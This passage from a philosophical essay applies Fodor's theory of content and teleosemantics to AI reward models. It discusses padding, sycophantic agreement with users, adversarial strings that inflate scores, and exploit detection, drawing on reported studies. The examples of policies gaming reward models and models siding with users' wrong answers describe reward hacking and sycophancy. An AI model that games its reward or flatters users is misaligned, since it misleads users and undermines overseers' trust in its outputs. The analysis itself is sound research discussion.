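Cummins raises a deeper difficulty using mice and shrews, which both cause the "mouse" state by looking like mice. We could break the link from mice to the state by making the observer stop responding to that look, but then shrews would lose their effect too. If we instead gave every mouse a disfiguring disease, shrews would keep their effect. To break the link from shrews, we could again remove the response to the look, which would also stop mice from causing the state, or we could teach the observer how shrews differ. The asymmetry appears only if we break the link from mice in the observer and the link from shrews at the shrews' end. Cummins admits that he has no decisive reply to someone who accepts this pair of rules, but he finds it hard to believe that a thought is about mice *because* of something so contrived.

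The same choice comes up with padded answers. Suppose a reward model responds to visible steps of working, which correct answers usually have and padding imitates. If we null the direction for visible steps, neither correctness nor padding raises the score. If we instead remove the steps from correct answers, correctness no longer raises the score but padding still does. Even the imaginary network that multiplies has this problem. We broke its link from correctness to score by setting q to 0, and padding lost its effect. If we had set q to its average of 1.5 for every answer, correctness would also have made no difference, but padding would have raised each score from 1.5 to 3.75. Fodor's conditions don't specify which value to use.

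Mark Greenberg argues more generally, in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* (2006), that part of the mechanism behind the law that is supposed to fix a state's content usually plays no role in the laws about its other causes. Removing that part would therefore disable that law and leave the others intact. For example, a reward model that can check arithmetic probably doesn't need the machinery it uses for checking to register that an answer is long, so disabling that machinery would leave the effect of length in place. But if Greenberg is right, ordinary thoughts about dogs would fail Fodor's test in much the same way, so failing it would hardly show that reward models have unusual, mixed contents.

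With these reservations, a researcher could still run the second half of the test on the newer models. She would compute a direction for correctness from correct and incorrect answers of equal length, null it, and check that the model's accuracy had dropped to about 50% on pairs of equal length. She would then give the model pairs of wrong answers that differed only in padding. The plan may fail at the first step, because correctness may not lie along one direction. *One Bias After Another* reports a similar problem with agreement, where nulling couldn't reduce agreement with users' errors without making the model worse in other ways, such as agreeing less when users were right.

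### Electrodes and nonsense strings

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that drugs or well-placed electrodes can trigger almost any brain state. An electrode's power to set off the "dog" state doesn't depend on dogs' power to do so, since the electrode would work just as well in a brain that had never responded to a dog. If such causes exist for nearly every state, then nearly every state fails Fodor's second condition, and his theory applies to almost none of them.

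The objection can be stated exactly for a reward model. If the score is w · h, adding any positive multiple of w to the hidden state raises the score, whatever the answer contains and whatever else the network responds to. Fodor could reply that his second condition covers only what "actually" causes the state, and that most people have never had electrodes in their brains and most reward models have never had vectors added to their hidden states.

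This defence works less well against odd strings. Suppose a policy in training finds a sequence of random-looking characters that raises the score of any answer it ends. The characters are ordinary input and have actually caused high scores. They may work by pushing the hidden state along w through some accident of the weights, and would still work if correct answers lost their effect. Most people would call those scores errors if they would call any score an error. But Fodor's theory helps least here, because a cause whose effect depends on no other cause breaks the second condition for every candidate content, including "helpful". A single string could then leave the score without content, even on ordinary answers.

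Other critics, William Seager among them, ask what could produce asymmetric dependence in the first place. Certain events in the brain make up the "dog" state, and plenty of things should be able to cause them. Why would foxes be able to do so only because dogs can? The obvious answer is that the state means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs, but the theory was supposed to explain meaning and can't begin from it. The same goes for a reward model if we say that length raises the score because the network takes length as evidence of a correct answer. To take one thing as evidence of another is already to represent something. (Fodor's theory also has trouble with causes that lie between an answer and its score, and with causes that depend on each other equally.)

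A partial reply may come from the network that multiplies, where padding has an effect only when q is above 0. We can describe the multiplication without mentioning evidence, belief or meaning, so a network's wiring could produce the dependence, though only if we break the link by setting q to 0. Researchers could look for this kind of wiring without nulling anything, but they would need to score padded wrong answers alongside padded correct ones. In the network that multiplies, padding raises a correct answer's score by 3.0 and a wrong answer's by 1.5, while in the network that adds, it raises both by 1.5.

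## Agreement with the user, where right and wrong agreement cannot be separated

Researchers can pad an answer without changing whether it is correct, so they can study the effect of length by itself. Agreement is harder to isolate, because an answer that agrees with a user who is right is also correct. Developers want a reward model to score that answer high and to score an answer that repeats a user's mistake low. If a model can't reward one without rewarding the other, we may not be able to use Fodor's test of asymmetric dependence to determine which of the two the score represents.

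### Suggesting an answer

*One Bias After Another* measured agreement in the same five reward models it tested on padding. It used four collections of multiple-choice questions, covering school maths, academic subjects, factual knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. The researchers had the user suggest an answer, in words such as "I think the answer is 12", and checked which option the reward model scored highest. They kept only the questions on which the model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion, because they reasoned that following the user might be sensible if the model had no good answer of its own.

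| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column of results and 100% in the second. The shortfalls in the second column are odd, because every model had already picked the correct option on these questions and the user was now supporting it. DeBERTa stayed with the correct option only 60.2% of the time. Some of its original picks were probably lucky, so almost any edit to the prompt would have changed them. The same instability may have inflated the first column. A control prompt with an added sentence that didn't suggest an answer would have shown by how much.

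The researchers then tried nulling, which had worked on length, with a direction computed from the difference between answers that matched the user's suggestion and answers that didn't. For each collection, they measured how often a wrong suggestion drew a model away from a correct answer, and how often a right suggestion corrected a model that had been wrong. These are the results for the four newer models on BigBench, the collection of reasoning tasks:

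| Reward model | Misled by a wrong suggestion, before nulling | After | Corrected by a right suggestion, before nulling | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% | 30.2% | 65.9% | 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% | 17.7% | 35.9% | 16.0% |

Nulling reduced how often wrong suggestions misled the model in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, and in all 17 it also reduced how often right suggestions corrected the model. In two of the other three, both rates rose slightly. In the last, AllenAI-Llama-8B on school maths, the rate of being misled rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and the rate of being corrected fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The paper concludes that agreement lies along the same direction as signals that the reward models need.

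### Jadeite and nephrite

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people called both jade before chemists could tell them apart. Longy notes in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that "jade" behaved like the name of a single natural kind until the 1860s. Suppose someone before then had an internal state that both minerals caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that Fodor's conditions can fail to select any content. It credits the case to Adams and Aizawa, among others.

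For the state to mean "jadeite", nephrite's power to cause it must depend on jadeite's, and not the other way round. But the observer responds only to what the two have in common, so if either stopped causing the state, the other would too. The dependence is symmetric, so the state can't mean "jadeite" or, by the same argument, "nephrite".

The Encyclopedia also rejects the obvious alternative, that the state means "jade", because breaking the link from either mineral would break the link from jade, and breaking the link from jade would break the links from both minerals. This step seems doubtful, because Fodor's second condition, as the Encyclopedia words it, covers only causes other than what the state means, and a lump of jadeite is jade. One could reply that the condition compares properties, and that being jadeite and being jade are different properties. But then the state means nothing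 at all, which is hard to believe of a lifelong jade collector.

No philosopher appears to have applied the jade example to reward models. In the parallel case, agreement with the user corresponds to jade, right agreement to jadeite, and wrong agreement to nephrite. Suppose a network can detect whether an answer matches the user's suggestion but not whether the suggestion is true. We could not stop it from rewarding wrong agreement without also stopping it from rewarding right agreement. By Fodor's conditions, its high score could not mean "agrees with a user who is right". It could mean "agrees with the user" if the objection to the Encyclopedia's last step is sound.

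The symmetry depends on what the observer can tell apart. After learning a chemical test, the collector could stop responding to nephrite but keep responding to jadeite. So before we apply the example to an actual reward model, we need to know whether the model can distinguish right agreement from wrong agreement.

### Does the score mean "agrees with the user"?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that reward models can learn "agreement is good" from comparisons. A model that had learned only this would side with right and wrong suggestions equally often. DeBERTa roughly did, siding with right suggestions 60.2% of the time and wrong ones 63.3% of the time. But "agrees with the user" is a poor candidate for the content of its score, for the same reason as "long", because we have no evidence that DeBERTa's other preferences depend on agreement.

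The proposal clearly fails for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which agreed with 95.9% of right suggestions and only 23.7% of wrong ones. Its score must respond to correctness, or to something correlated with it, as well as to agreement. The 72.2-point gap slightly exaggerates the effect of correctness because the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly without a suggestion, so right suggestions always matched the model's own answer and wrong ones always contradicted it.

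A fairer comparison includes only suggestions that opposed the model's own choice. On school maths, wrong suggestions misled Skywork-Qwen-8B 25.2% of the time, while right ones corrected it 35.3% of the time. The figures were 21.9% and 45.2% on academic subjects, 19.5% and 36.9% on factual questions, and 36.5% and 57.0% on BigBench. Right suggestions were more effective on all four collections. This could be partly because the model's preferences were weaker on the questions it got wrong, which would make any suggestion more effective there.

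A simple mixture of rewarding correctness and rewarding agreement fits these results better than agreement alone. In a made-up example, a reward model adds 1.5 to the score of whichever option the user suggests. If the correct option leads by 2 without a suggestion, it still leads by 0.5 when the user suggests its closest rival. If it leads by 1, it falls behind by 0.5. A right suggestion widens the lead, so the model would side with every right suggestion on the questions that the researchers kept. It would side with a wrong suggestion whenever the correct option led it by less than 1.5. AllenAI-Llama-8B looks much like this, siding with 99.6% of right suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones.

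Neither response depends on the other, as in the network that adds a fixed amount for padding, so this isn't the jade case. Fodor's conditions would instead favour a mixed content, roughly "correct or suggested by the user", under which siding with a wrong suggestion would not be a mistake.

### What the models get right without a suggestion

One could object to calling these scores correct, because the reward models scored the right option highest on every one of these questions when nobody suggested an answer. On this view, the models could identify the right option, so they must have been in error when they later scored the user's wrong one higher.

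Unless the models guessed correctly by luck, the objection rules out the explanation that they can't do the sum. It also counts against "agrees with the user" as the whole content, because agreement gives no reason to rank one option above another when nobody has suggested anything.

But the objection doesn't rule out the mixture. If nobody has suggested an answer, "correct" and "correct or suggested by the user" apply to the same options, so on either reading the model should pick the right one. The two readings differ only when the user suggests a wrong answer, and in those cases the reward models often favored the user's answer. Claiming that the questions without suggestions fix the meaning of the score is an appeal to normal conditions, and Fodor's objection to such appeals applies here. We need a reason to think the score keeps that meaning when a user offers an opinion.

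It is also unclear whether a model still has the right answer available after reading a wrong suggestion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a user's stated opinion affects a language model's processing early and biases which answer it retrieves. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different components suppress the correct answer the model has already given. This suppression looks more like overriding a correct judgment, whereas a model that reads a stated opinion may never reach one. If stated opinions affect reward models in the same way, their success without a suggestion is weak evidence of what they represent when a suggestion is present.

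### A suggestion as evidence

Another reply is that a user's suggestion is often evidence. People who say "I think the answer is 12" are right more often than chance on most subjects, and a careful judge would take that into account. Suppose that a judge considers only two options and gives the first a 70% chance of being correct. A user who is right 80% of the time on such questions suggests the second. If his reliability is independent of the judge's own evidence, the log-odds are

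ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 0.847 − 1.386 = −0.539

The judge should then give the user's option a 63% chance. If the judge had started at 95% for the first option, the log-odds would be 2.944 − 1.386 = 1.558, and that option would still have an 83% chance. A model that follows this rule adds a fixed bonus to the suggested option, as the network in the made-up example does. As with the planted phrase, the bonus alone doesn't show whether the model rewards agreement for its own sake or uses it as a sign of correctness.

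Recent work on chat models gives this reply some support. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four chat models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed claims that the prompt attributed to sources other than the user, and did so more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and an apparently reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often than the user's. It made little difference whether the prompt told a model that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's identity still mattered somewhat, because an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

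Shapira and colleagues also found a trade-off similar to the one in the nulling experiment. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from more credible sources, compared with Sonnet's 98%. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both kinds of adoption. Nulling may have hurt the reward models for a similar reason, by making them less responsive to what the user had told them, whether or not it was useful.

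The evidence reply supports the helpfulness reading, although people usually offer it in the model's defence. If a reward model scores a suggested answer higher because the suggestion is evidence of correctness, the score is about correctness, and a high score for a wrong answer is false. A doctor who trusts a normally reliable blood test may be reasonable and still be wrong about the patient. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. So a score can misrepresent an answer even if the score was reasonable given the evidence.

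How much weight a user's suggestion deserves is a separate question. *BASIL* (2025) compares language models' probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule. Deferring to the user increased the error of models that already updated too much on evidence. It usually reduced the error of models that updated too little, though the paper treats this as two faults that happen to offset each other.

These studies all tested models that write answers, so none shows that reward models use suggestions as evidence. Researchers could test a reward model by crediting the same suggestion to a textbook, a stranger or the user, and by varying how reliable each appears. They could also have the user express a wish, such as "I'm hoping the answer is 12". This is no evidence about a sum, but an answer of 12 would still please the user. If the wish raised the score of an agreeing answer as much as an opinion did,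 the model would seem to reward agreement for its own sake. Even then, the raters may have preferred such answers, in which case the score could be correct on the approval reading.

### Looking before the last layer

The failure of nulling doesn't show that right and wrong agreement are inseparable. The researchers computed their direction from agreement in general rather than from the difference between right and wrong agreement, so we would expect removing it to weaken both kinds. Nulling also didn't fully break the link from suggestions to scores. If it had, and had changed nothing else, the models would have chosen the same options as they did without a suggestion, and the rates of being misled and corrected would both have fallen to about zero. But Skywork-Qwen-8B was still misled between 15.3% and 22.3% of the time.

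*One Bias After Another* also trained a simple classifier to distinguish right agreement from wrong using the last hidden state. The classifier scored between 0.491 and 0.771 (0.5 is guessing), with the highest result for Skywork-Qwen-8B. But it pooled answers to different questions, while a reward model learns only to compare answers to the same question. On the questions the researchers kept, guessing that a suggestion is right whenever Skywork-Qwen-8B favors it scores 0.861 on the same scale. Part of that score comes from how they chose the questions, but the hidden states may still distinguish right from wrong agreement better than the classifier's results suggest.

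The distinction may also be clearer before the final layers, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues found for language models in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025). They computed separate directions for right and wrong agreement, using simple sums and facts that the models could answer correctly. In the early layers of one model, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. Adding the direction for wrong agreement made the model repeat more false claims but hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones.

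The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, on which two of the five reward models are built. Reward-model training may have altered the pattern, and the distinction in the middle layers may only reflect whether the claim is true. But a network that represents whether a claim is true is no longer in the jade collector's position, because something inside it could break one link and leave the other, even if nulling the last layer can't.

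These results cover only one form of sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* tested agreement only on questions with checkable answers, so its results don't show how reward models treat a user's views on politics or his plan to quit his job. Praise is also distinct from agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both directions for agreement at every layer, and that they could increase praise without much effect on agreement. A reward model might therefore reward agreement and penalise praise, or the reverse.

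Nadaf (2026) tested agreement and praise together in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models. Each pair set an honest correction against flattering agreement with a false claim. Two reward models, an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM, both penalised the flattering version, with effect sizes of −5.82 and −11.92. These large effect sizes each come from only two pairs. The effect size is the average difference in score divided by the spread of the differences, so it is large whenever the two differences are similar. Penalties of 1.0 and 1.2 give −7.8, and so do penalties of 0.010 and 0.012. A model that rejected wrong suggestions 69.2% of the time, as Skywork-Llama-8B did, would reject both in 48% of such tests.

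Nadaf also tried adding six directions to the activations of the older Skywork model, including one he computed for agreement, and all six raised the score. They included directions for confidence and for hedging, its opposite. So although the increase from the agreement direction seems to conflict with the penalty, it is only weak evidence that the model rewards agreement in particular.

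## Exploits that the inner layers distinguish and the score does not

The last layer of a reward model turns several thousand numbers into one, so two answers can differ greatly in the network's activations and still get the same score. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference between genuine answers and exploits, which score highly because of a cue or trick. The exploits came from a language model that had learned to get high scores without giving better answers. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate whether an answer was genuine from the reward model's activations just before the last layer. They then compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with scores above 0.85, and asked GPT-4 to judge the same answers from the text alone.

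| Average | Genuine answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Classifier's estimate from the activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Beigi and colleagues conclude that the activations carry information about exploits that the score lacks. If so, the reward model may be wrong by its own standard when it scores an exploit highly, and we could say so without first determining what the raters wanted.

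The scores in the top row are close because the researchers selected for high scores. If we picked 500 men and 500 women who were all taller than 185 cm, the two groups' average heights would be close too, although men are generally taller. So the table shows that the classifier can separate exploits from good answers where the score can't, but not how often the reward model confuses the two.

The genuine answers were preferred answers from a preference dataset, while a trained language model wrote the exploits. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise that model's writing, even though the prompts came from the same source. Beigi and colleagues argue that the activations reveal more than the text does, but they compared a classifier trained on labelled examples with GPT-4, which had only a prompt. A fairer comparison would train a second classifier on the text with the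 same labels.

Some of what the classifier learned carries over from one cue to another. A classifier trained on sycophancy or on length reached an AUC of 0.75–0.77 on the other, close to the 0.79 of one trained and tested on length. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so 0.5 is guessing. Training a policy against either fault also reduced the other. When one of the two domains was code that games its tests, the AUC was only 0.55–0.62. The network may represent flattery and padding in partly similar ways, but it doesn't seem to have one general marker for exploits.

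### Reworded answers and bold text

Other researchers have looked inside reward models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope each feature will represent something recognisable. *SAFER* (2025), for example, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to safety.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly until someone rewords them without changing their meaning. On Anthropic's preference data, a classifier distinguished the reworded pairs from the originals with only 51–56% accuracy when it used the average raw activations of one layer, but with 92–95% accuracy when it used sparse autoencoder features of the same layer. The autoencoder computes its features from those activations, so the information was in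 them before averaging, and whether a classifier can detect it depends partly on which representation the classifier uses.

This partly supports Beigi and colleagues. The activations made it easy to detect that answers had been reworded, but apparently not to work out which answer was better. For one Skywork reward model, the classifier using sparse features detected rewording with 94.6% accuracy, while the better of two attempted repairs restored the correct ranking in only 29.5% of the reworded pairs.

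Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, went further by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the score. Using 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting and one without, they found ten features that responded to the formatting in each of six reward models, and set those features to zero. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on tests where the wrong answer had the richer formatting, and fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer had it. When both answers had the same formatting, it fell by only about 1 point.

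The reward models had therefore been using these features, and suppressing them did little harm to judgments of content. But suppression removed only part of the bias. It reduced the gap in average accuracy between cases where formatting favoured the correct answer and cases where it favoured the wrong one from 41.9 points to 29.5. A cruder method, which subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%.

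### Information that nothing reads

An exploit's high score is arguably a mistake by the reward model's own standard, because the model seems able to distinguish exploits from good answers. In this respect it seems less like someone who mistakes a distant fox for a dog than like a teacher who notices that an essay is copied and gives it an A anyway. The teacher's grade conflicts with something she already knows, so we can criticise it without bringing in an outside standard.

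But the teacher did the noticing herself, whereas in the reward model's case a classifier that somebody else attached did it. A blood sample contains information about cholesterol, but a glucose meter doesn't respond to that information, so it makes no mistake about cholesterol. It would be odd to say that the meter represents the patient's cholesterol and then ignores it. Likewise, the last layer of a reward model may not respond to the inner layers' information about exploits, in which case it makes no mistake about exploits.

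Much of the information in the hidden state must have no effect on the score. In one of the reward models that Nadaf studied, the hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers, and the score depends on a single weighted sum of them, so a difference between two answers that leaves this sum unchanged can't affect the score. A classifier trained on the activations could probably detect which answers mention France, even among answers with equal scores, but this wouldn't show that the reward model was wrong to score those answers highly.

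The classifier learned where to draw the line from labels the researchers supplied. Beigi and colleagues had chosen its examples of exploits partly by how the activations differed from those of preferred answers, which could have made its success circular. When they dropped that criterion, the average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, so the classifier's success isn't just an effect of how they picked the examples. But the idea that an exploit is a bad answer still came from the researchers and their measures of quality.

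Perhaps the reward model does use the information, but other features outweigh it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. One, s, is 1 for a genuine answer and −1 for an exploit. The other, q, covers everything else that raises the score. In one network the score is just q, and a genuine answer and an exploit both have a q of 2.5. In another the score is q + 0.5s, so a genuine answer with a q of 2 and an exploit with a q of 3 both score 2.5. A classifier that reads s separates the answers perfectly in both networks, although only the second penalises exploits. Selecting exploits for their high scores will tend to pick those whose other features offset any such penalty.

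Researchers could find out which network a real reward model resembles by changing the activations that the classifier relies on and seeing whether the score changes, much as Sun and colleagues did with formatting. Adding up what each part of the network contributes to the score is not a safe substitute. Nadaf did this for two reward models, then swapped each part's activations between the preferred and the rejected answer. The contributions didn't predict the effects of the swaps, with rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027.

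Even if the score responded to information about exploits, the high score might not be a mistake, because on the disjunctive reading 2.5 is the correct value of the second network's mixture. A smoke alarm with a loose wire is a clearer case of error by a system's own standard, since its sensor detects smoke and the wire is supposed to carry the sensor's output to the bell. To say the same of a reward model, we would need evidence that training had connected the exploit information to the score and that the connection had failed.

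### Magnets in the mud

An answer's helpfulness can affect the score only through features of the text, such as visible steps, correct terms or a calm tone. Exploits can have these features without being helpful. The distality problem is to explain why the score does not mean that the answer has these features. If it did, an exploit's high score would be correct. Roche and Sober used this problem to test probabilistic theories.

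Dretske's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is an ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets. The magnets steer it towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen mud, where it can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up to its death. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. The history of selection fits both descriptions, because the magnets indicate the mud by indicating the field.

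Giving the bacterium a second way to find the mud would move the disjunction problem one step further along the causal chain without solving it. If the bacterium could also find the mud by sensing dim light, its internal state might mean "magnetic north or dim light". Reward models have many routes from helpfulness to the score, but the score could similarly mean "has visible steps or correct terms or a calm tone".

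Dretske replied that if a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearer causes that its internal state could mean instead. Philosophers disagree about whether this reply works. Even if it does, it would help little with a finished reward model, because the ways such a model can detect something are fixed.

### Eagles, clouds and aeroplanes

Papineau and Millikan avoid the problem by starting with how a system uses a signal. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These are good responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the second call means "eagle". It would mean this even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes regularly caused it, because looking up helps a monkey survive only if there is an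 eagle.

More generally, suppose the user of a signal responds with behaviour whose function is to bring about a certain end. The signal then represents whatever condition ensures that the behaviour will bring about that end, not the signal's nearer causes. A pattern of light on a monkey's retina may cause the call, but the call represents the eagle, because the eagle makes looking up worthwhile. The user could be another animal or another part of the same animal's brain. The user doesn't need desires, which Papineau's account of belief relies on and a reward model seems to lack.

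False alarms can outnumber true ones. Looking up needlessly is much less dangerous for a monkey than missing an eagle, so evolution may favour calling at the slightest sign of one. By the same reasoning, a score could mean "helpful" even if most of a reward model's highest scores went to exploits.

### What is policy training for?

If we extend this account to reward models, the obvious user of the score is policy training. It responds to a high score by making similar answers more common. If its job is to produce a policy that gives helpful answers, this response succeeds when the high-scoring answer is helpful, so a high score means "helpful". If its job is to produce a policy whose answers people approve of, a high score means that they would approve of the answer. Here are the resulting verdicts on three answers with high scores:

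| Answer with a high score | If the job is to produce helpful answers | If the job is to produce approved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful flattery that people enjoy | mistaken | mistake-free |
| Unhelpful padding that people find tiresome | mistaken | mistaken |
| A blunt correction that helps but annoys people | mistake-free | mistaken |

Making padded answers more common serves neither job when people dislike padding, so neither job supports "helpful or padded" as the content of a high score. A high score doesn't mean "has visible steps" either, because teaching the policy to write steps that lead nowhere doesn't help. The account therefore gives a reason to reject both the mixture and nearer causes such as visible steps, but we still have to say what policy training is for.

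Papineau's own way of identifying a part's job makes this harder. He thinks a part's specific job is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within a larger system. The heart's is to pump blood rather than to get oxygen around the body, because the lungs share that second job. The most immediate effect of policy training is a policy whose answers score higher. If that were its whole job, a high score could never be wrong, since making any high-scoring answer more common tends to raise the average score.

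To leave room for error, we have to look past the higher scores to what they were supposed to achieve. Papineau holds that a frog's brain state represents a flying insect because the job of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch insects, even though the first thing the system does is move the head or tongue. But a frog that caught only specks of dirt would starve, while a policy that flatters people may do very well commercially. As with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, we may not be able to identify a single job for the scores even from a company's decisions about which policy to keep.

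Millikan also requires the producer and the user of a signal to have adapted to each other, through evolution or learning. A reward model whose weights stay fixed during policy training can't adapt to what the policy learns from its scores. At most, developers could supply this adaptation by replacing a reward model when they dislike the resulting policy.

Another objection is that this account can assign a content far beyond anything the system detects. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt them at dawn. A mutation lets some kimu detect red and makes them approach it. They climb hills to see the sunrise, the snorf can't follow, and the mutation spreads. The kimu seem to represent red, but approaching red helps them only by taking them away from snorf, so on Papineau's account their internal state means something like "free of snorf". Similarly,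 on this account, the score of a reward model that detects only visible steps might mean "helpful".

Papineau replies that what the state represents depends on what else it does. If the kimu also used the same visual state to find apples and avoid blood, it might well represent red. If the state only ever leads them away from snorf, "free of snorf" is a less strange reading. The score is usually used only to select or reinforce answers, so on Papineau's view it more plausibly represents "helpful" than "has visible steps", provided that its job is to produce helpful answers.

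However, a classifier can use the activations to adjust the score. During policy training, Beigi and colleagues multiplied each score by a power of their classifier's estimate. With the averages from the first table and a power of 2, a genuine answer's reward falls from 0.91 to 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72, while an exploit's falls from 0.89 to 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04. A policy built on Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy rate of 36.4% with this adjustment, compared with 67.6% after ordinary training. Measured helpfulness was almost the same (78.6 with the adjustment and 79.2 without).

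On Papineau's account, the activations could now represent that an answer is an exploit, because a later part of the system uses them to withhold reward from exploits. Nothing inside the reward model has changed. So the classifier's earlier success shows that the activations were suitable for this use, but not that they already represented exploits when only the last layer used them.

### If the score is only evidence

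Ordinary policy training treats the score as the quantity to maximise. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that in people and animals, reward signals are instead evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind estimates this quantity and aims at it. The signal is like a pattern on the retina, which changes our estimate of an object's distance but is not itself what we are estimating.

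Theories of reinforcement learning usually treat reward as both a simple signal from which the brain learns and what the agent ultimately wants. De Font-Reaulx proposes separating these roles. If innate signals from food, sex and pain played both, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered the pleasant ones. If achieving sophisticated goals played both, we would have to explain how anyone learned those goals without already having something to aim at. On his view, pressing the button only produces misleading evidence, which someone who knows where the signal came from can discount, as we discount an optical illusion.

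De Font-Reaulx's proposal is about natural agents, and several things would have to be true for it to apply to reward models too. If it did apply, a high score would be evidence of helpfulness, and an exploit would be a kind of illusion.

Some part of the system would have to estimate helpfulness and treat the score as evidence about it. Ordinary policy training often includes a network that predicts future reward, but that reward comes from the score. De Font-Reaulx contrasts this standard case, in which the same number is both the training signal and the target, with his own. Beigi and colleagues' classifier is a step towards his case because it discounts suspicious scores, though it learned to identify them from the researchers' labels.

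The score would also have to be free of systematic error. De Font-Reaulx notes that a standard learning rule can find the hidden value from a noisy signal if, among other conditions, the signal is right on average in each situation. If the hidden value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the rule fails however long the agent learns. A bonus for flattery is an error of this kind. If a reward model adds 0.3 for each unit of flattery, an answer with 4 units scores 1.2 too high every time, and averaging over a million such answers won't remove the excess.

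Finally, something would have to make the score evidence of helpfulness *in particular*, because the same high score can also be evidence that raters would prefer the answer and that it is long. De Font-Reaulx identifies basic value in natural agents by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation. If a policy has a quantity with that role, ordinary training seems more likely to have shaped that quantity around whatever earns high scores, including flattery, than around helpfulness.

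## Rewards built from written criteria, and the appeal to designers' purposes

A high reward score can be evidence of several things at once. It might be evidence of helpfulness in particular because people use it to measure helpfulness, which is how we usually decide what an instrument measures. This idea is easiest to examine with a reward whose parts all have English names, because then we don't have to guess what mixture it computes.

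Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the document into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One criterion covers overstated certainty, for example, and another covers excessively harsh feedback. The researchers kept 89 criteria, mostly those on which answers in their experiments differed enough to be informative. A language model grades each answer on all 89, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades:

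r(x, y) = β₁g₁(x, y) + β₂g₂(x, y) + … + β₈₉g₈₉(x, y)

### How rankings become weights

The researchers derived the initial weights from models' rankings of answers instead of choosing the weights themselves. They showed a model the whole constitution and several answers to a prompt, and asked which answer best followed the constitution's principles. They then removed that answer and asked again, until they had a complete ranking. They did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model also graded the answers, and the researchers later trained it on answers that its own reward had selected.

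They fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings. In this model, a ranking is a series of choices, and an answer with reward r has a chance of being picked next that is proportional to e^r. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 66.5% chance of being picked from the three, and the second then has a 73.1% chance of being picked over the third. The ranking has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Fitting finds the weights that make the observed rankings most probable.

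The sign of a weight shows which way the rankings leaned when the other grades were equal. In a made-up case, two answers differ only by one grade on sycophancy. If the model ranks the more sycophantic answer first 55% of the time, the best-fitting weight is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. At 45%, it is −0.20.

The first version of the sycophancy criterion looked for features such as praise. But praise can be deserved, so the researchers changed the criterion to compare the model's answer with the one it gives after they remove any sign of what the user wants to hear. For example, if the model rates a user's poem 5 out of 5 when he says he likes it, but 3 when he gives no opinion, the criterion measures the two-point shift towards what he wants to hear.

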